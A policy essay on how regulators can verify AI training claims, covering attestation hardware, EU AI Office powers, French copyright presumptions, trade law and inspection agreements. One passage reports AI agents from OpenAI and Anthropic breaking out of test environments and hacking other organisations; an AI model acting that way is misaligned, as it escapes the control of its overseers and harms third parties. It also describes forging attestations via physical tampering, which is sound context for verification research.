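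The regulator has to trust the manufacturer, its key and the design of the protected area. It also has to trust that nobody has tampered with the machine. In 2025, several groups of researchers tampered with servers by placing inexpensive devices between the processor and its memory, where they could observe or alter the encrypted data passing between the two. In some of the attacks, they recovered keys used to sign attestations. Anyone with such a key can sign a convincing statement about a calculation that never took place.

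Manufacturers generally don't promise protection against physical attacks like these. That may be reasonable for a hospital that rents a server from a large cloud company, since the cloud company has little to gain from attacking its own customers. A regulator checking a foreign developer is in a worse position, because the developer may own the servers, can spend months alone with them, and has a reason to cheat. Seals, cameras and inspections would make an attack harder, but they bring back the need for access to the site.

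New hardware could be designed on the assumption that its owner may try to tamper with it. One proposal, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would put a security processor next to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could record how the chip is used or block work that breaks an agreed rule, and the parties could update the rules after the chip was sold. With an open design, a government would also not have to trust a few foreign manufacturers.

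Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect specialised verification chips to take six to ten years to design, certify and install. They think an open design would take longer still, because countries would have to agree on it. Their estimate may be too long, since they are arguing for a competing approach, but even on a much faster schedule, the chips already in data centres would lack this protection.

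### What none of these methods covers

All four methods can tie a model to a particular file of training data, but none can show that the developer described the file truthfully. If a developer labels a pirated library "licensed books", the hashes will match, the repeated steps will give the right weights, and the zero-knowledge proof will be valid. Akgül and colleagues report that their system enforced its limits on data sources with no violations, but the system relies on the labels it receives. Allen and colleagues make a similar point about authenticated downloads, which can prove that a weather report came from a certain website but not that the report is correct. An inspector who can search the data may recognise known books, but needs contracts and invoices to find out whether the developer had a licence for them.

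A training record can't cover training done before the record began, so if a developer claims to have trained a model from scratch, the verifier needs to know that its starting weights were random. The verifier can ensure this by supplying a random number that the developer must use to generate those weights. A developer that starts from someone else's model, or trains on text that another model wrote, needs a record for that model too.

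For models already released, it is too late to make the commitments that replay and zero-knowledge proofs depend on. A developer that kept its data, code and checkpoints can still let an inspector repeat some training steps, but it will have chosen which logs to present after learning what the accusation was. Repeating the whole run from random starting weights would provide stronger evidence, but it would cost roughly as much as the original training and work only if the developer could reproduce the rounding in its original calculations. Many developers of existing models may no longer have everything these checks require.

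Finally, a developer can decline to take part. A refusal is stronger evidence of a violation when such records are common. Suppose 90% of compliant developers supply a record and only 30% of violators do. A regulator that starts with a 50% estimate of a violation should raise it to about 88% when a developer refuses. If only 5% of compliant developers and 1% of violators supply a record, a refusal raises the estimate to just 51%. The second case is closer to the present, when an honest developer can refuse because the tools don't yet work on a model as large as its own.

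## What can an importing regulator do when the model does not show the answer?

A law can impose consequences on a developer for refusing to supply a training record, even when the refusal is weak evidence of a violation. Authorities that police food, medicines and clothing have done this for years, because they also enforce rules about events abroad that may not be detectable in the goods.

### How authorities check other imports

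Sometimes a laboratory test is enough. The EU bars genetically modified crops that it hasn't authorised. A transgenic crop contains inserted DNA, usually from another species, and a laboratory can look for the insert with PCR, a technique that repeatedly copies a chosen stretch of DNA. Each cycle can double the copies, so 30 cycles can turn one copy into about a billion. If the insert isn't there, PCR has nothing to copy. In 2006, after traces of an unauthorised American rice turned up in the commercial supply, the EU demanded a laboratory report with every shipment of US long-grain rice.

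This kind of test can't show that many gene-edited crops were gene-edited. The breeder may have changed a single letter of the plant's own DNA, and the same change can also arise by natural mutation. A laboratory that knows where to look can find the changed letter, but it can't tell what changed it. In 2020, researchers published what they presented as the first test for a gene-edited crop, a PCR test for a herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape from the US company Cibus. The EU's network of official laboratories replied that the test detected the mutation but couldn't show that gene editing had caused it. Cibus attributed the mutation to chance. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the rules, and one argument for the exemption was that the rules were hard to enforce.

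For medicines, the United States relies on factory inspections. The law counts a drug as "adulterated" if its factory didn't follow good manufacturing practice, even if every tablet is pure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't force a factory in India or China to let inspectors in. But since 2012 the law has also treated a drug as adulterated if its factory delays, limits or refuses an inspection, and the FDA can then stop the drug at the border without showing that anything is wrong with the tablets.

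Other regimes rely on suppliers' records. The EU's deforestation law, whose start the EU has postponed twice, requires importers of palm oil, cocoa and several other products to submit the coordinates of the land that produced them. Officials can compare the coordinates with satellite images from before and after the law's cut-off date. An importer can still lie about which plot a product came from, but officials can independently check at least part of the record.

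The US law on forced labour in China's Xinjiang region goes furthest. Since June 2022, customs officers have presumed that forced labour went into anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list. To bring the goods in, the importer must either show that they have no connection with the region or the listed companies, or prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody was forced to make them. Customs can sometimes test where cotton grew, because local soil and water affect the chemistry of the fibre, but no test of a shirt can show whether the person who picked the cotton was free to leave. Independent auditors can't work freely in Xinjiang either, so the law counts missing evidence against the importer.

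All of these methods have an equivalent for AI models. But customs can hold a container of cotton at the port until the importer produces the papers, while a model's weights arrive as a download. If a regulator asks for papers a week later, thousands of copies may already be in the country.

### The EU's three powers

The EU has given its AI Office several of these tools. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had three powers over providers of general-purpose models, which Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes as steps in an escalating sequence:

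- Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself and appoint independent experts to help.
- Under Article 93, it can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the Act sets the same maximum for refusing information or access as for breaking the underlying rule, not the lower 1% or €7.5 million that Christoph gives. The lawyer Elisabetta Righini told The Next Web that blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". If the fine for refusing were lower, a provider with something serious to hide would do better to refuse.

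A regulator normally asks for documents before evaluating the model itself. The European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after a warning from its scientific panel. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards.

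The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July, specifies the access that the Commission may request. It may ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own staff. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation.

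The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do, which helps keep the test questions secret. To keep the evaluators independent, the Commission must consider any contracts an outside expert had with that provider, or any other provider, in at least the 12 months before appointing the expert.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping the model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs a preliminary finding that the provider has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. A provider that skipped its safety tests on a model that can help make weapons might meet that standard, but one that left a pirated library out of its training summary probably wouldn't.

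Providers may challenge this power in court. An implementing regulation is supposed to fill in the details of a law, and this one rests on two provisions of the AI Act, which concern evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that the Commission has created a new power instead of a procedure, much as Quintais argues that a recital can't create a new copyright duty.

### Which power reaches the training logs?

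The implementing regulation lists many kinds of access, but all of them concern the model as it exists now. A model may be hosted in a different place from the cluster that trained it. "Source code" could include the training code, and "all levels of access granted to employees" might include the training data if employees can open it. But Article 92 provides for access to the model, so a provider could reasonably object that a log from last year is not part of the model.

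Article 91 is a better basis for demanding logs. It lets the Commission ask for the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the Commission suspects that a provider's summary omits a pirated library, it could ask for the list of training files and their hashes, invoices from data suppliers, and logs showing which files the training program read. It could then use Article 92 to check whether the model reproduces long passages from the library.

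Neither article helps if the records don't exist. A provider of a closed model can be fined for failing to keep the technical documentation, but that documentation can contain much less than a log would. An open-source provider below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't have to write it at all. Unlike in competition cases, the Commission also has no express power in this part of the Act to enter a provider's premises, so it can't search them for a log that the provider says it deleted.

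Time limits are less of an obstacle. The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal request or other investigative step restarts the period, normally up to a limit of ten years. A provider that deletes its logs after one year may therefore face questions about them for another four, but the implementing regulation does not require it to keep them that long.

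### The first investigations

The Commission began using its new powers soon after it acquired them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported in September that the Commission had asked several unnamed developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright compliance. By October it had sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken out of test environments over the summer and hacked other organisations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient.

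Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had not opened either investigation by 6 December, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The investigations could begin in December or slip to January.

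These cases will test how far the Act covers what happens before release. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission might still treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, the Office will struggle to enforce any rule about supervision during development until a provider puts the resulting model on the market.

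OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the incidents; the Commission didn't discover them by evaluating a model. An office with 140 staff, 40 of whom work on AI safety according to Agence Europe, can't look closely at every provider and will depend heavily on disclosures, complaints and whistleblowers. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

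### Presuming that a work was used

A songwriter or novelist has none of the AI Office's powers and can rarely show from the model that a provider trained on a particular work. Some legislators therefore want courts to presume that the provider did unless it shows otherwise.

The European Parliament asked the Commission in March 2026 to propose such a presumption for providers that fail to meet full transparency duties. A provider that lost in court would also have to pay the copyright holder's reasonable legal costs. According to Communia (2026), an earlier draft called for a presumption that providers couldn't rebut. Few if any providers publish the itemised list of works that Parliament wants, so at present the presumption would apply to nearly every provider and cover every relevant protected work.

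The European Commission hasn't taken up the proposal. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it promised to look into ways to strengthen copyright holders' position and help them obtain information, but it didn't commit to a presumption.

France has a more specific bill. Under the version in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court in a civil case would presume that the provider of a model or system had used a protected work as soon as one indication from its development, deployment or output made this plausible. The Senate has passed the bill. A committee of the National Assembly approved a compromise amendment on 18 November (Burnod, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*, 2026), but the Assembly ran out of time to debate the bill the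 next day (Journal du Net, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée*, 2026).

The case for a presumption is that only the provider can easily find the answer. A provider that kept its data can search it for a novel in minutes, while the novelist may have to pay for membership tests that usually miss books that appear only once in the training data. The Conseil d'Etat, which advises the French government and parliament on draft laws, accepted this reasoning in its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026). It concluded that the bill would reduce an imbalance of information without making the trial unfair, since the provider could still present evidence and ask for an expert to examine its data under rules that protect trade secrets. It also thought that EU law lets member states set such rules of evidence.

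The Conseil's examples of a possible indication include the model's answers, technical reports, scientific articles and facts that emerge from court cases abroad. Foreign cases can help an importing country because American courts can force companies to hand over internal documents. A US ruling of June 2025 recorded that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, a fact that a French author could not have established by questioning Claude.

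An opinion article, Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), objects that the bill requires providers to prove a negative, which is impossible, and that it will multiply lawsuits. The first objection is right for a provider that kept no records, but much weaker for one with a complete and credible data list. The presumption would therefore reward providers for keeping records, which may be the best argument for it. But the June text also applied to pending cases, and a provider that trained a model in 2022 could not have known that it would need to prove which books it had left out.

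The low threshold is a more serious problem. Suppose a publisher owns 10,000 books, a provider used none of them, and the publisher runs a test with a 1% false-positive rate. The test will flag about 100 books. If a flag counts as an indication, the provider has to disprove about 100 false claims. *Amendement N°AC15* (Thevenot, 2026), proposed by a member of the Assembly, would instead require several serious and consistent indications. Two tests like the publisher's with independent errors would both flag only about one of the 10,000 books, though tests of the same model rarely make independent errors. A judge could reach a similar result under the original wording by deciding that a single weak test score doesn't make it plausible that the provider used the book.

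*Amendement N°AC9* (Bothorel, 2026) would have exempted any provider that meets the transparency duties in Article 53 of the AI Act. The committee was right to reject it, because an author can't learn from the public summary that Article 53 requires whether a provider used her book.

Digital companies have also warned that some models might leave the French market. But *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) notes that they gave no examples, so it is hard to know how seriously to take the warning.

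Even a successful presumption would establish only that the provider used a work, and the Conseil stresses that this does not establish infringement. The provider could still argue that the exception for text and data mining permitted the copying, or that the copying happened in a country where French copyright law doesn't apply. Getty, for example, lost its copyright claim against Stability AI despite having proof that the company used its photographs.

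The presumption could also apply to a company that had nothing to do with the training. At the Conseil's suggestion, the bill covers providers of both models and systems, so an author could sue a French start-up that built an app on a foreign open-weight model. The start-up could bring the model's developer into the case and pass the liability on. But if the developer has no assets in France and ignores the court, the start-up may have to pay the damages itself.

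### What trade law allows

A government that restricts foreign models because of how they were trained may have to defend the restriction under trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally bar members from treating imported goods worse than "like" domestic goods. A model trained on pirated books and one trained on licensed books probably count as "like" if they do the same things for the same customers. Applying the same training rule to domestic and foreign developers helps a government's case, but may not be enough if the rule hurts foreign developers more.

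In the early 1990s, international trade law seemed to leave little room for rules about production abroad. A panel under GATT, the WTO's predecessor, ruled against a US ban on tuna from countries whose fishing fleets killed too many dolphins, partly because the ban concerned how people caught the fish rather than the fish itself. Later rulings were more permissive. In 1998, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a US ban on shrimp caught without devices to protect sea turtles could fall under an exception for conserving natural resources. But it ruled against how the United States had applied the ban, because the United States had demanded essentially its own programme from every exporting country and negotiated seriously with only some of them. The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that protected turtles equally well, and in 2001 it defeated Malaysia's challenge to the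 revised rules.

Judging by the shrimp case, a regulator of AI models would have trouble defending a rule that accepted only audits by its own country's firms, or only evidence from one manufacturer's secure chips. It would be safer to state what the evidence must establish and accept any method that does so equally well. WTO law also has exceptions for measures that protect public morals or human life and health, and for measures needed to enforce other laws, including copyright law, but a government can't use them to justify arbitrary discrimination.

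These precedents concern goods, but a model that customers reach through an interface looks more like a service. Under the separate agreement on services, a country has to treat foreign suppliers no worse than its own only in the sectors it has listed, and subject to any limits it has stated. WTO members have never settled how to classify downloads. A complaint might not get a final ruling anyway, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so a country that loses can block the result by appealing. Political retaliation may be a bigger deterrent. The Next Web reports that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July under a different law.

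Some newer trade agreements protect source code directly. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each government from demanding access to the source code of another party's software, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing or selling the software. But a regulator or court may still require a company to hand over the code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action, as long as the code is protected from disclosure. So Mexico could probably demand an American developer's training code as part of an investigation of that developer, but not from every developer as a condition of entry.

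It isn't clear whether such clauses cover weights. Developers don't write weights as source code, and a list of billions of numbers is not obviously an algorithm expressed in source code. The training program is clearly source code, so these clauses may give more protection to the evidence of how a model was trained than to the model itself. The EU has accepted similar clauses, with exceptions, in its agreements with the United Kingdom and Japan. It has no such agreement with the United States or China, where most leading developers are based.

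### When anyone can download the weights

All the EU's powers depend on the provider wanting something from the EU. A foreign developer might instead post its weights online, earn nothing in Europe, have no office or bank account there, and ignore every letter from regulators.

In a similar case under data protection law, authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI about €90 million in total between 2022 and 2024. Clearview, an American facial-recognition company that scraped photographs of faces from the web, has no office in the EU and maintains that EU law doesn't apply to it. The earlier fines didn't change its conduct, so the Dutch authority began investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable.

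In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it used the data for training. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority called the answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights and run them.

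A regulator that can't reach the developer can still act against companies in its jurisdiction that distribute or host the model. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that most people get open models from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that a US ban could cover all of these companies. He is discussing models that fail safety reviews, but a regulator could do the same with models that break a training rule. He also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who disagrees and thinks a ban would stop only legitimate users from using the models, while "bad actors abroad would simply download them".

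Which side is right depends on the purpose of the rule. If it is meant to stop companies from profiting from pirated books, keeping a model out of ordinary businesses mostly does that, and a few private downloads matter little. But those few downloads may matter more than everything the ban prevents when the aim is to keep terrorists from getting a model that can help make weapons. MacCarthy accepts that US law can't easily reach offshore facilities, and thinks the answer is cooperation, particularly with China.

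A platform also has to recognise the banned model. If it searches only for the hash of the original file, an uploader can get round the ban by changing a single weight. Comparing weights, as is done to identify a model's parent, would work much better, but the platform would need to compare new uploads with every banned model and use a test that still works if the uploader has reordered the neurons.

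Regulators can also put duties on companies that use a model. A government could refuse to buy any product whose supplier can't document how the underlying model was trained, as it might refuse timber without papers. In the EU, some of these companies already have such duties. According to the Commission's 2025 guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. That company must then give the AI Office documents about training it didn't do, and may have to use another model.

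These measures mostly hurt local users. A developer that gives away its weights loses little when Europe bans them, while European companies lose a free model that their competitors elsewhere can still use. A ban gives the developer a reason to cooperate only if the developer also sells something in Europe, such as access to a paid version, or expects to later.

### Inspection agreements between states

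If the evidence is in another country and the developer won't supply it, the importing government can ask the other government for help. The United States and the EU already accept each other's inspections of drug factories, so an American official doesn't have to revisit a plant in Belgium that local inspectors have approved. Two countries with similar training rules could do the same for AI developers, if each trusted the other's inspectors to be as strict with domestic companies as with foreign ones.

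China and the United States don't have that kind of trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines what rival states could verify about each other's AI. It deliberately makes the problem hard by assuming that developers can spread training over many small data centres, that algorithms improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies use the same technology and want to keep their work secret. It concludes that states couldn't verify rules about computation in data centres today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

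Their plan has four main steps:

1. The states inspect the hardware in the data centres that the agreement covers, and then monitor it continuously.
2. As a data centre trains a model, security features in its chips or separate devices on its network record cryptographic commitments, such as hashes, to the data and code.
3. The two states build a neutral data centre that they secure together. The state under inspection submits the real data there, and the commitments show that it hasn't substituted anything.
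4. The other state runs its tests inside the neutral data centre, and only the results come out.

In a dispute over pirated books, for example, a European regulator could supply a secret list of books and a Chinese developer could supply its full training data. A program that both sides had checked would search the data for the books and report which ones it found. The regulator wouldn't see the rest of the data, and the developer wouldn't learn which other books the regulator had looked for. The search could support the developer's claim that it left out a book, but not a claim that it had a licence for the books it used.

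Harack and colleagues prefer devices on the network to new features inside the AI chips. Chips are so complex that a rival state could never be sure they had no hidden functions. Separate devices could use older, simpler technology that both sides can inspect. Harack and colleagues think designing and installing them might take as little as several months of focused effort. That seems optimistic for the whole system, since they also say the cost and difficulty of deploying it at scale are open questions.

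Harack and colleagues would look for undeclared data centres using satellite images, records of electricity infrastructure and intelligence. These methods work best for very large training runs. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand stolen patient letters takes too little equipment to show up in satellite images, so this kind of agreement suits rules about the largest models much better than rules about small amounts of data.

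The political obstacles may be harder to overcome than the technical ones. An importing country with a small market has little to offer in return for access to another country's data centres, and even the EU would be asking China or the United States to open facilities they regard as strategic. MacCarthy thinks the United States could gain leverage by requiring all models, including open ones, to comply with its safety rules before they enter its market. The EU could do the same with its own market.

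Inspectors could start interviewing the engineers who assembled the training data much sooner, but Harack and colleagues consider such arrangements too unreliable to support an agreement on their own. Their reasons are that engineers may lie to protect their employer or government, and that inspectors who see enough to catch them may also learn secrets the host state wants to keep.
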